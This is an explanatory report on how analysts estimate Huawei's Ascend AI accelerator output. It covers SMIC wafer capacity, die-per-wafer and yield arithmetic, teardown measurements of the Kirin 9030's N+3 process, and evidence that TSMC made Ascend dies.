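# What Chip Teardowns and Yield Evidence Can and Cannot Reveal About Production Capacity

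## How a wafer becomes an AI chip, and what production capacity means

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do the huge amounts of simple arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and the United States restricts their sale to China. The main Chinese alternative is the Ascend line, designed by Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications and electronics group. The number of Ascends Huawei can make affects whether the American restrictions work and how much computing power Chinese AI developers will have. Neither Huawei nor Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes most of Huawei's advanced chips, publishes this number, so outside analysts try to infer it from dismantled devices, leaks, imports of factory equipment and company accounts.

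The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators. For 2026, it projects 1.5 million for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Each Ascend is also less powerful. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that first shipped in 2022, the 2026 figures are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

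### From wafer to accelerator

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon less than a millimetre thick. Advanced factories use wafers 300 mm across, also called 12-inch wafers, while many older lines still use 8-inch ones. Machines build circuits on the disc layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a sensitive coating, and other machines then etch that pattern into the surface or deposit new material on it. The cycle repeats until the wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular circuits, each called a die.

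Huawei designs its chips and leaves most of the fabrication to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's accelerators. SMIC, in Shanghai, describes itself as the second-largest "pure-play" foundry, one whose main business is making chips for others. That ranking excludes firms such as Samsung, which also make their own chips. Foundries give each generation of their technology, called a process node, a label such as "7 nm" or SMIC's "N+3". The label does not correspond to any measurement on the chip, though newer nodes generally fit more transistors into each square millimetre. The newest nodes rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China cannot buy. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and builds its finest layers in several passes, which adds cost and more chances of error.

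A teaching handout from WPI, an engineering university in Massachusetts, describes the usual order of chip production. The manufacturer fabricates the dies on a wafer, tests each one electrically before cutting the wafer, packages those that pass, and then tests the packaged parts. Some dies fail at each test. In the handout's example, a wafer holds 785 dies, of which 71 (9%) pass the first test and 67 of those (95%) pass the second. An engineer could truthfully report a yield of 9%, 95%, or 8.5% for the two tests together, so a yield figure means very little unless the stage is given.

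An accelerator's logic dies do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of vertically stacked memory dies, supplies them with data. The packaging plant sets several HBM stacks beside the logic dies on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and encloses everything in one package. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are established suppliers of HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only recently begun to expand its own output.

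People use the word "chip" for both the bare die and the complete package, which causes much confusion about Huawei. Lithography limits a single logic die to roughly 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several dies in one package. Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI attributes the smaller size to yield, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a fatal flaw.

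### Five quantities that reports run together

Installed capacity is the number of wafers that a factory's machines could process in a month. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports a capacity of more than a million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. SMIC counts each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 of these, so the total equals more than 440,000 12-inch wafers. It covers everything SMIC makes, on old nodes and new. For the advanced lines alone, at 7 nm and below, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. By the 2025 estimate, only about a tenth of SMIC's capacity is relevant to Huawei's Ascend chips.

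Factories also run below capacity. TSMC shipped 12.9 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2024, when its capacity was 16 to 17 million. SMIC has been running much closer to its limit. Its utilisation (wafers produced divided by estimated capacity) averaged 97.3% across all its lines in the third quarter of 2026, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a report from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). If the advanced lines are equally full, extra wafers for Huawei have to come from new machines or be taken from other customers.

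Allocation is the share of those wafers that goes to one product. SMIC's advanced lines make phone processors and other firms' AI chips as well as Ascends. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought Ascends had a fairly small share, because small phone chips made better business sense on an immature process. The share can change quickly. In November 2025, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES carried a report that SMIC capacity had gone to Huawei as China ran short of advanced chips, and people familiar with the matter described pressure from Beijing. A year later, Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quoted SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, on the company's decision to adjust its allocation because demand from Chinese customers was growing faster than demand from others. Zhao gave no figure for any one customer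 or node.

Dies made are the working pieces of silicon that come off the wafers, and they outnumber the accelerators that will contain them. A Bloomberg story from September 2025, which Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, cited anonymous sources who spoke of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, and also of 600,000 units of the 910C and 100,000 of a new four-die model. These figures are consistent, since 600,000 packages with two dies each and 100,000 with four use exactly 1.6 million dies. A reader who took 1.6 million as the number of accelerators would have overstated the plan by a factor of 2.3. The sources' totals also included dies that Huawei already had in stock, so the die count didn't measure a year's manufacture either.

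Finished accelerators are packages that have passed final test. Their number can fall far short of what the supply of dies would allow. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough logic dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs (an older model with a single die), yet they expected Huawei to complete only 805,000 Ascends of all kinds, because it lacked the HBM for more.

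Accelerators shipped are those sent to customers. A package that passes its test in December may ship in January, and the maker may keep some for itself. In 2025 Huawei told customers that it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, according to the same Bloomberg sources, and it was holding about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for state-linked projects. An analyst who counted only outside sales would have missed a third of those units. Even careful analysts mix production with shipments. Patel and colleagues describe their 2024 figure of 507,000 as both Huawei's "production" and units "shipped" in one sentence, and Epoch AI's comparison for 2025 sets Huawei's production against Nvidia's sales. The difference is probably small over a full year, but it matters more when a company is building up stock or a leak covers a single quarter.

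### The production chain, with one example

These quantities link up by multiplication:

good dies = wafer starts × allocation × candidate dies per wafer × yield

Wafer starts are the wafers that a factory begins processing in a given period, so they reflect how heavily the factory uses its capacity as well as how much it has. Candidate dies are all the complete dies that fit on a wafer, good or bad. Their number depends on geometry. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's area gives too high a figure, because rectangles do not fill a circle and the partial dies around the rim are scrap. AnySilicon, a chip-industry website, gives the common correction, which subtracts a term for the edge. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, it is

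$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

The term after the minus sign is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. For the 910C's logic die, *A* is 665 mm² and *d* is 300 mm. The area ratio is 106.3 and the edge correction is 25.8, which leaves about 80 candidate dies. The formula assumes a square die and ignores the narrow strips between dies where the saw cuts, so a real layout may hold a few more or fewer.

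If 40% of the candidates work (an illustrative figure, since the true one is disputed), the wafer gives 32 good dies, enough for 16 two-die accelerators before packaging losses. The same formula gives about 143 candidates for a 400 mm² die like the Ascend 950's. Even if yield stayed at 40%, a wafer would supply 57 good dies, enough for 28 accelerators.

Logic dies are only one of the inputs, and the scarcest input sets the total:

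finished accelerators = the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per package), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per package) and (packaging capacity), less packaging losses

Patel and colleagues treat 13 million HBM stacks as enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight stacks each. The 16 accelerators from the example wafer would need 128 stacks. If Huawei had only 96, it could finish 12 accelerators and would store the remaining eight good logic dies. A stock of finished dies, called a die bank, can also let a company make more accelerators than its current wafer output would allow. By Patel and colleagues' count, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, enough for over 1.4 million 910Cs without any SMIC wafers. The output of SMIC's factories and the number of Ascends on the market can therefore differ widely in any one year.

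The estimate multiplies several factors together, so an error in any one of them changes the answer by the same proportion. Doubling the assumed yield doubles the dies, and so does doubling the allocation, which makes it hard to recover the separate factors from a total. The SMIC dies that Patel and colleagues expected for 2025 total nearly 2.5 million. SMIC would need about 6,500 wafers a month to make them at a 40% yield, and about 13,000 at 20%. Both numbers fit easily within 45,000 wafers of advanced capacity. Even an exact die count would therefore not reveal whether SMIC had a good process and gave Huawei few wafers, or a poor process and gave it many. The two cases have very different implications for the next year, since a factory with a poor process has more room to improve without new machines.

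This arithmetic can also catch mistakes. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million candidate dies of the 910C's size, so even a perfect yield would not produce that many. At a 40% yield, output would be 640,000 a month, or 7.7 million a year, so the statement makes sense as an annual figure.

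### Which evidence bears on which link

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Teardowns, in which engineers take a device apart and image its chips, are strongest on geometry. The area of a die determines how many candidate dies fit on a wafer, and an open package shows how many logic dies and memory stacks each accelerator uses. A teardown can also reveal who made the parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of an Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which is a reason not to estimate Ascend output from SMIC's wafers alone. But a working chip does not show how many others on its wafer failed. The teardown company TechInsights offers a calculator for good dies per wafer, and users have to enter the defect density (the average number of chip-killing flaws per square centimetre) themselves, since it cannot be worked out from the die's dimensions.

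Leaks can cover any link in the production chain, including yield and allocation, about which outsiders have almost no other direct information. But leaked figures often come without definitions, which can make them hard to interpret, as with the 1.6 million dies in the Bloomberg story. That total was also partly a forecast, because it relied on Huawei's internal yield estimates.

Analysts can use equipment imports to estimate installed capacity, or roughly how many wafers a country's factories could process, but imports are much less useful for working out what kinds of wafers they would be. Patel and colleagues point out that the NXT:1980, a DUV machine from the Dutch company ASML, can do 7 nm-class work and that ASML may still sell it to China, even to some SMIC sites. The same machine can also print much older kinds of chip, so an analyst can't tell from its arrival alone whether SMIC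 will use it for Ascends.

Company accounts contain the firmest numbers, but they cover wafers, not the chips made from them. SMIC reports its total capacity, utilisation, wafers sold and revenue. It also divides its wafer revenue among five uses, with no separate category for AI accelerators. 凤凰网 lists the five for the third quarter of 2026 as smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected and wearable devices, and industrial and automotive products. DIGITIMES reported in October 2022 that SMIC had stopped disclosing in 2020 the share of sales from its FinFET processes (which use fin-shaped transistors, at 14 nm and later nodes), and in the first quarter of 2022 had dropped its breakdown of revenue by node altogether. TSMC still publishes that breakdown, and in 2024 nodes of 7 nm and below accounted for 69% of its wafer revenue.

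## Process node, and what measuring a sliced chip establishes

Until about 2000, a process node's name gave the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. Chipmakers then found ways to improve their chips without shortening the gate, and they kept lowering the number. The transistors of a "7 nm" node have gates 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum. Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, complained in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess* that some companies had moved to smaller numbers with little or no gain in density. Intel's own labels are not much better as a guide to density. WikiChip's *MTr/mm²* lists Intel's 14 nm process at 44.67 million transistors per square millimetre and its later 14++ version at only 37.22 million.

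SMIC's process names are harder still to interpret, because the company has published no roadmap matching N+1, N+2 and N+3 to the numbers other foundries use. According to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), observers spent months guessing whether Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9030, was made on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights took the chip apart and identified the process as N+3. Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (June 2026) gives a much fuller public account, with measurements by SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also produced Patel and colleagues' Ascend estimates.

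### Opening, slicing and imaging a chip

Engineers begin by removing the package, either chemically or mechanically. They can mill off a metal lid shared by several dies, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering. In the Kirin 9030, a memory package sits on top of the processor, so the memory must come off first. Engineers can sometimes measure dies without opening the package. Ahmad and Wagner inferred the size of CXMT's memory dies from X-ray computed tomography, the technique used in hospital CT scans, and found it consistent with CXMT's known G4 process.

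Analysts next photograph the bare die, which shows the outlines of the processor cores, graphics units and memory blocks, and measure the area of each. The Kirin 9030 is about 140 mm², almost the same as its predecessor, the Kirin 9020, which SMIC made on N+2. Huawei used the denser N+3 process to add a fourth mid-sized processor core, two more graphics units and larger caches. The formula in the previous section gives about 450 candidate dies per wafer for a 140 mm² die on either node, so N+3 gave Huawei a better phone chip but no more candidates per wafer.

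Measuring the process requires a cross-section, a cut down through the die that exposes its layers edge-on. *CRESS* (2026), a paper on attacks that use hardware reverse engineering, explains that the cut shows the chip's materials and dimensions, which indicate its technology node. An engineer with a database of earlier chips can match these measurements to a specific process. SemiAnalysis cut the Kirin in two directions. One cut, across the fins (the thin upright walls of silicon that carry the current), shows their profile and the height of the logic cells. The other, at right angles to the first, shows the gates in a row.

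These features are too small for an optical microscope. A scanning electron microscope sweeps an electron beam over the surface, and a transmission electron microscope (TEM) sends the beam through a very thin slice, which resolves finer detail. SemiAnalysis used TEM for the cross-sections. The beam also makes atoms in the sample emit X-rays at energies that depend on the element, so an engineer can map where each material lies. This technique is called energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy. In the Kirin work, one cut through the graphics area appeared to show an unusual kind of logic cell, with three fins of one type and five of the other, but element mapping showed that the cut had missed the logic and gone through a block of memory beside it.

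Engineers who want the whole circuit must also strip the die layer by layer and photograph each layer. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) warns that a single scratch from dust can end the work on a sample. Analyzing the process alone doesn't require this, but the cutting still destroys the chip.

### The dimensions that define a process

Most of the measurements are pitches. A pitch is the distance from one feature to the next identical one, so it includes the feature and the gap beside it.

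Fin pitch is the distance between neighbouring fins. Contacted gate pitch ("gate pitch" in this section) is the distance between neighbouring gates with room for an electrical contact between them. Chip designers build logic from ready-made blocks called standard cells, which all have the same height and sit in rows, so the cell height determines how many rows fit on the die. The layers of metal wiring above the transistors are numbered upwards from M0, and each has its own metal pitch.

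Memory needs a separate measurement. Most on-chip memory is SRAM, which usually stores each bit in a six-transistor cell. Caches contain millions of these cells, so the area of each cell limits how much cache a chip can hold.

### How two lengths become a density

Bohr wanted chipmakers to publish one comparable number for logic. Dividing a chip's transistor count by its area doesn't work, because the answer depends on how much cache the designers chose and how fast they wanted the chip to run. Multiplying gate pitch by metal pitch leaves out the design of the cells. He revived an older formula that takes two common cells, one very small and one large. The small one is a two-input NAND gate, which has four transistors. The large one is a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit and has extra circuitry for testing. With *T* for the number of transistors in a cell and *A* for its area, the density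 is

$$D = 0.6\,\frac{T_{\text{NAND}}}{A_{\text{NAND}}} + 0.4\,\frac{T_{\text{flip-flop}}}{A_{\text{flip-flop}}}$$

The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in a typical design. The formula leaves out SRAM, and Bohr wanted companies to report the size of the SRAM cell alongside the formula's result. WikiChip adds that real chips are less dense than the formula suggests, because designers have to spread out the areas that run hot.

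For N+3, Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm. A NAND gate three gate pitches wide then covers 0.039 mm² per million cells, or 102.6 million transistors per mm². A flip-flop with 32 transistors, 19 pitches wide, comes to 129.6 million per mm². Weighting the two densities at 60% and 40% gives 113.4 million, the figure Ahmad and Wagner report. The same two cell widths also reproduce their densities for TSMC's N6 and for two future SMIC nodes that they sketch. The reported density is therefore a calculation from two measured lengths and a pair of standard cells, not a count of the transistors on the Kirin.

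Cell width also affects density. Neighbouring cells need a gap to isolate them electrically, which used to take up two gate pitches but takes up only one in newer processes. SemiWiki reported from a company presentation that the equivalent change at Intel gave about 20% more density on the 10 nm process. Measuring the gate pitch alone would not have shown this gain.

The same formula gives the density gain from N+2 to N+3. SMIC cut the cell height from 252 nm to 228 nm and the gate pitch from 63 nm to 57 nm, about 9.5% each. If cells are the same number of gate pitches wide in both nodes, each N+3 cell takes up 0.905 × 0.905 = 0.819 of the area of an N+2 cell, so the same wafer area holds 1 ÷ 0.819 = 1.22 times as many cells.

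The die photographs support the calculation. Ahmad and Wagner found that one repeated block of cache shrank from 0.0477 to 0.0392 mm², or 18%, and the mid-sized processor cores shrank by about 22% with almost no change in their design. They caution that N+2's memory cells were unusually large, so part of the memory shrinkage is SMIC catching up with other 7 nm processes.

### The Kirin 9030 against a chip from TSMC

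SemiAnalysis took the Kirin 9030 Pro from a Huawei Mate 80 Pro phone and compared it with the MediaTek Helio G99, a 29 mm² processor for budget phones that TSMC makes on its N6 process. N6 is a good reference because it is also a refinement of a 7 nm process and TSMC could use EUV machines for it. The N+2 column below is calculated from the percentage changes Ahmad and Wagner give, and its density from the formula above.

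| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

N+3 and N6 have equal gate pitches, so N+3's 5% lead comes entirely from its shorter cell (240 ÷ 228 = 1.05). SMIC shortened the cell partly by placing the gate's electrical contact directly above the active transistor, whereas N6 puts it to one side. Both processes use only two fins per transistor in their dense cells, which saves space but weakens the current. N+3's fins are taller and narrower, about 9.5 times as high as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. Tall fins carry more current but are harder to make.

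N+3's M0 pitch drew the headlines. At 32.5 nm, it is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which Intel makes on 18A, its most advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner put the comparison in their title and then called it an "incomplete cherry picked metric". M0 only connects points inside a cell. 18A can go down to 32 nm, but Intel chose a looser pitch for Panther Lake, whose designers relied on larger, faster cells. Intel could do this because 18A delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. On the 60/40 density measure, N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A's densest cells.

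The finished chip performs like Android flagships from about three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 W, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 W. SMIC isn't responsible for the whole gap, because Apple uses newer TSMC nodes and its cores are also better designed.

### Whether N+3 is a 7 nm or a 5 nm process

TechInsights describes N+3 as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology and found it "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Other outlets gave N+3 different labels based on this finding. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* placed it between 7 nm and 5 nm, heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* described it as most comparable to improved 7 nm processes, and SemiAnalysis calls it SMIC's third-generation 7 nm.

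The density figures resolve most of this disagreement. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could reach 137.8 million transistors per mm², which they consider level with TSMC's 5 nm process. N+3 would need 22% more density to match that, the same gain SMIC made between N+2 and N+3. N+3 is therefore roughly midway between SMIC's previous process and TSMC's 5 nm, and both "almost 5 nm" and "still 7 nm" are reasonable descriptions of it. Labels from different companies are even less comparable. Intel's "10 nm" process has a density of about 100.8 million transistors per mm², only 6% below TSMC's N6.

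The node label matters to a production estimate mainly because of density, which affects how large a die Huawei needs for a given amount of computing power. The useful density figure for that purpose is 113 million, but it applies only to N+3, and the Kirin teardown can't establish which process Huawei uses for any particular Ascend chip.

### Counting the patterning steps

A DUV machine can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. For finer lines, the foundry prints temporary ridges, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin lines, one from each side, which halves the pitch. This is called self-aligned double patterning. Repeating the process on those lines reduces the pitch to a quarter of the original, which is called quadruple patterning.

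An analyst can therefore work backwards from a layer's pitch to how it was patterned. The Kirin's M1 and M2 layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are within reach of double patterning. M0, at 32.5 nm, is too fine, so SMIC must have printed ridges about 130 nm apart and halved the pitch twice. On N6, the M0, M2 and M3 layers have a pitch of about 40 nm, so double patterning is enough, according to Ahmad and Wagner. Line widths can also indicate the method, because small errors in the film repeat every two lines after double patterning and every four after quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner found widths alternating between two values on the Kirin's M1 and M2. On M0 they could measure the pattern only coarsely, as widths alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm, so the pitch is stronger evidence for that layer.

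The fin pattern was harder to interpret. In the processor cores, the fins sit about 32 nm apart, with wider gaps that alternate between 78 and 88 nm. The logic alone would have fitted an odd scheme with ridges at two different spacings, 120 and 110 nm. When Ahmad and Wagner added the fin pattern from the memory cell they had first mistaken for logic, a simpler scheme fitted both, with ridges every 128 nm across the whole die and that spacing quartered to 32 nm for the fins. Gaps of 78 and 88 nm do not exactly fit a 32 nm grid, so this is a best fit and may change with more samples.

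Cross-sections can't directly show what kind of light made a pattern. Ahmad and Wagner say that their cross-sections distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but not one wavelength from another. The claim that SMIC made N+3 without EUV therefore rests largely on the export controls. The quadruple patterning is consistent with that claim, since a foundry with working EUV machines would probably have printed M0 more directly.

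The quadruple patterning of M0 is good evidence that N+3 is harder to make than N6 and probably costs more per wafer, since extra passes add cost and chances of error. The M0 wires also show some visible signs of this difficulty, such as trenches that narrow towards the bottom more than those on the layers above, although a slight narrowing is deliberate because it helps the copper fill the trench.

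Measuring a sliced chip doesn't reveal the yield, because the chip is one that worked. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected yield problems with SMIC's approach, according to the website Parameter, but gave no figure. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* also lists yield risk among the drawbacks of SMIC's methods without giving a number.

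### How far to trust a few cuts

The typical cross-section in the Kirin work is 562.5 nm wide, enough for about two and a half cells, on a die nearly 12 mm across. Ahmad and Wagner describe their fin dimensions as approximate, based on a handful of cuts, and put more weight on the difference between the two chips than on the absolute numbers. Their N6 results give some idea of the error. They measured a fin pitch of 34 nm, where published lists for the closely related N7 process usually give 33 nm, and an M2 pitch of about 43 nm, which they think sparse wiring had inflated from 40 nm. These discrepancies of 3% to 8% are about as large as N+3's 5% density lead over N6, so it is safe to call N+3 about as dense as N6 but less safe to call it denser. The 22% gain over N+2 is too large for errors of this size to explain, and die photographs showing smaller blocks independently support it. However,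 SemiAnalysis had not taken apart a Kirin 9020 itself and used a die photograph from Kurnal.

Some of the published values are estimates. The memory cell that SemiAnalysis cut through has eight transistors and an area of 0.0463 µm². The big caches use a denser six-transistor cell, and Ahmad and Wagner calculated its area as 0.0260 µm² without imaging one. With so few cuts, failing to find something is also weak evidence that it is absent. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of standard cells on the Kirin, whereas TSMC offers a dense set and a fast set on N6, and they suggest this is because SMIC has fewer customers to serve. But they looked at only three processor cores, and their search for other cells in the graphics area hit memory by accident, so a second set could exist elsewhere on the die.

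Readers can't easily check one laboratory against the other because each puts part of its work behind a paywall. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* publicly describes what was measured, but only subscribers get the dimensions, density comparisons and list of lithography masks. SemiAnalysis publishes most of its dimensions for free but charges for its analysis of materials and process flow. The public part of the TechInsights work agrees with SemiAnalysis on the main points, that N+3 is clearly denser than N+2 and falls short of 5 nm. The two firms are rivals, so neither has a reason to hide the other's mistakes.

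### The teardown business, and China's restrictions on it

Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move* traces TechInsights, based in Ottawa, to the 1980s, when the local chip firm MOSAID began dissecting memory devices. Oakley Capital invested in TechInsights in 2017 and agreed in 2021 to take a majority stake through a newer fund, alongside the investment firm CVC (2021). To compete with TechInsights, SemiAnalysis spent about 18 months building a laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon. The Kirin article was the laboratory's first public report.

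The SemiAnalysis article is also an advertisement that invites readers to commission teardowns and describes TechInsights as up for sale and short of investment in equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, nobody has officially confirmed the sale. SemiAnalysis also publishes estimates of Huawei's output, so even if its teardown and production figures agree, both come from the same company.

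Access to Chinese hardware has become a political matter. On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights and nine subsidiaries on its "unreliable entity list". According to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025), a trade bulletin from a Shenzhen agency, the listed companies may not trade with China or make new investments there. Organisations and individuals inside China may not do business or cooperate with them, and in particular may not send them data or sensitive information. In a statement on its website, the ministry accused the companies of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China" and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese firms. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) connected the decision to TechInsights' work on Huawei's chips since 2023.

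The restrictions appear to remain in place. A trade truce between China and the United States in November 2025 eased measures from that March and April, but the announcement reported in Xinhua's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025) covered only those two rounds. Global Trade Alert's *China*, a record of trade measures, gives no revocation date for the October listing.

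The ban has not stopped TechInsights from obtaining Huawei phones. The Mate 80 went on sale in November 2025, after the ban, and TechInsights published its first analysis of the phone's processor on 11 December. A fuller study, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), followed in March. Anyone can buy a phone in a shop and carry it abroad. Ascend accelerators go mostly to Chinese companies and data centres, which now risk breaking the order if they pass one to TechInsights, so the ban probably does more to limit analysis of the chips that matter most for AI. SemiAnalysis was not among the 14 companies and organisations on the October list.

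## Origin and date: who made the die, and when

The dimensions that define a process also help to identify the factory. An engineer can compare a die's pitches, cell height, wiring layers and memory cells with those of dies of known origin. Cell height and gate pitch are weak evidence on their own, because SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's N6 differ in them by about as much as the measurement error. Their M1 pitches, 42 nm for N+2 and 57 nm for N6, differ by more than measurement error can explain.

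This method needs a reference die, which a new process doesn't have. TechInsights described its evidence for assigning the Kirin 9030 to N+3 as structural and dimensional. No N+3 die had been published for comparison, so TechInsights probably relied on the chip's resemblance to N+2 and its mismatch with every TSMC and Samsung process.

Markings on the die are easier to read but establish less. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* lists the processor in Huawei's original Ascend 910 as Hi1980-RTCV100, a code from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary. The code identifies the design but not the foundry, since Huawei could have two foundries make chips with the same name. The layout is better evidence because each foundry's standard cells have their own heights and widths, so a design moved to another foundry has blocks of different sizes. If two dies match block for block, they almost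 certainly came from the same process.

### Date codes and the Kirin 9006C

Chip packages usually carry a date code. Huawei's Kirin 9006C, a laptop processor, is marked "2035-CN", which 3DTested's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC* reads as week 35 of 2020 (24 to 30 August), with packaging probably in China. The code dates the packaging, so the die must be older. The laptop goes on sale after the chip is packaged, possibly years later.

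The gap mattered because Huawei put the chip in the Qingyun L540, its newest laptop at the end of 2023. A few months earlier, Huawei had released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, so a "5 nm" chip in a new Huawei product looked like SMIC's next step. Industry experts speculated that SMIC had reached 5 nm by working around American sanctions, according to Taipei Times (2024).

TechInsights bought the laptop and took it apart, and its *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* concludes "with high confidence" that TSMC made the chip. The die had the same wiring layers and process node as the Kirin 9000, a phone processor TSMC made in 2020, and the package was similar. The date code on the package was also consistent with this, as it was about two weeks before TSMC stopped supplying Huawei on 15 September 2020. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024) reported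 the result in January.

3DTested points out that the 9006C's published specifications were identical to the Kirin 9000's, a clue that was available without a teardown. The website couldn't explain why Huawei had left such an expensive chip unused for three years, but a reader commented that an older Huawei laptop, the L420, already contained it. Huawei had probably been using its stock all along.

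### Who made the Ascend 910B and 910C

TSMC made the original Ascend 910 from 2019 until the sanctions of 2020. The 910B first appeared in Huawei's technical documents in October 2022, and Huawei probably began marketing it in 2023. By then TSMC could not legally work for Huawei, and SMIC had the only 7 nm line in China, so observers credited the 910B to SMIC. In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described it as a chip that Huawei made domestically. This attribution relied on the assumption that the export controls had worked.

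The area of a die depends on its design as well as its process, so it cannot identify the foundry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reported on die photographs by the enthusiast Kurnalsalts. The main die had grown from 456 mm² in the 910 to 666 mm² in the 910B, while the number of AI cores had fallen from 32 to 25. Tom's Hardware thought SMIC's process might pack transistors less densely than TSMC's, and called it unlikely that Huawei had enlarged the cores enough to explain the difference. But CSET had already found two changes that take up space, a second vector unit in every core and a shared cache of 192 MB instead of 32 MB. The two sources also disagreed about which SMIC process was used, with Tom's Hardware naming N+1 and CSET naming N+2.

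In October 2024 TechInsights dismantled a 910B and found a TSMC die, according to people who described its unpublished report to Bloomberg (Bloomberg Law, *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*, 2024). Huawei responded that the 910B did not exist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. That is hard to reconcile with CSET's finding that Baidu, Tencent and iFLYTEK had bought it. The Tom's Hardware article also called it impossible for Huawei to use an intermediary to get such a complex design past TSMC unnoticed.

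Reuters soon identified Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as a possible intermediary. Its sources, cited in TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*, said Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) noted that Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. TSMC nevertheless stopped supplying Sophgo and reported it to the American government, which sanctioned Sophgo.

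Some coverage kept the older attribution. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* still said that the 910B and 910C had "nothing to do with TSMC". According to the article, TSMC had only made more of the old 2019 die, and the 910C contained a single new die from SMIC.

TechInsights obtained the 910C and finished its first analyses in August 2025, according to its notice (TechInsights, 2025). On 3 October, TechInsights announced that several samples contained TSMC dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). It also found HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, made by Samsung in one sample and by SK Hynix in another. The 910C's two dies had the same design as the 910B's.

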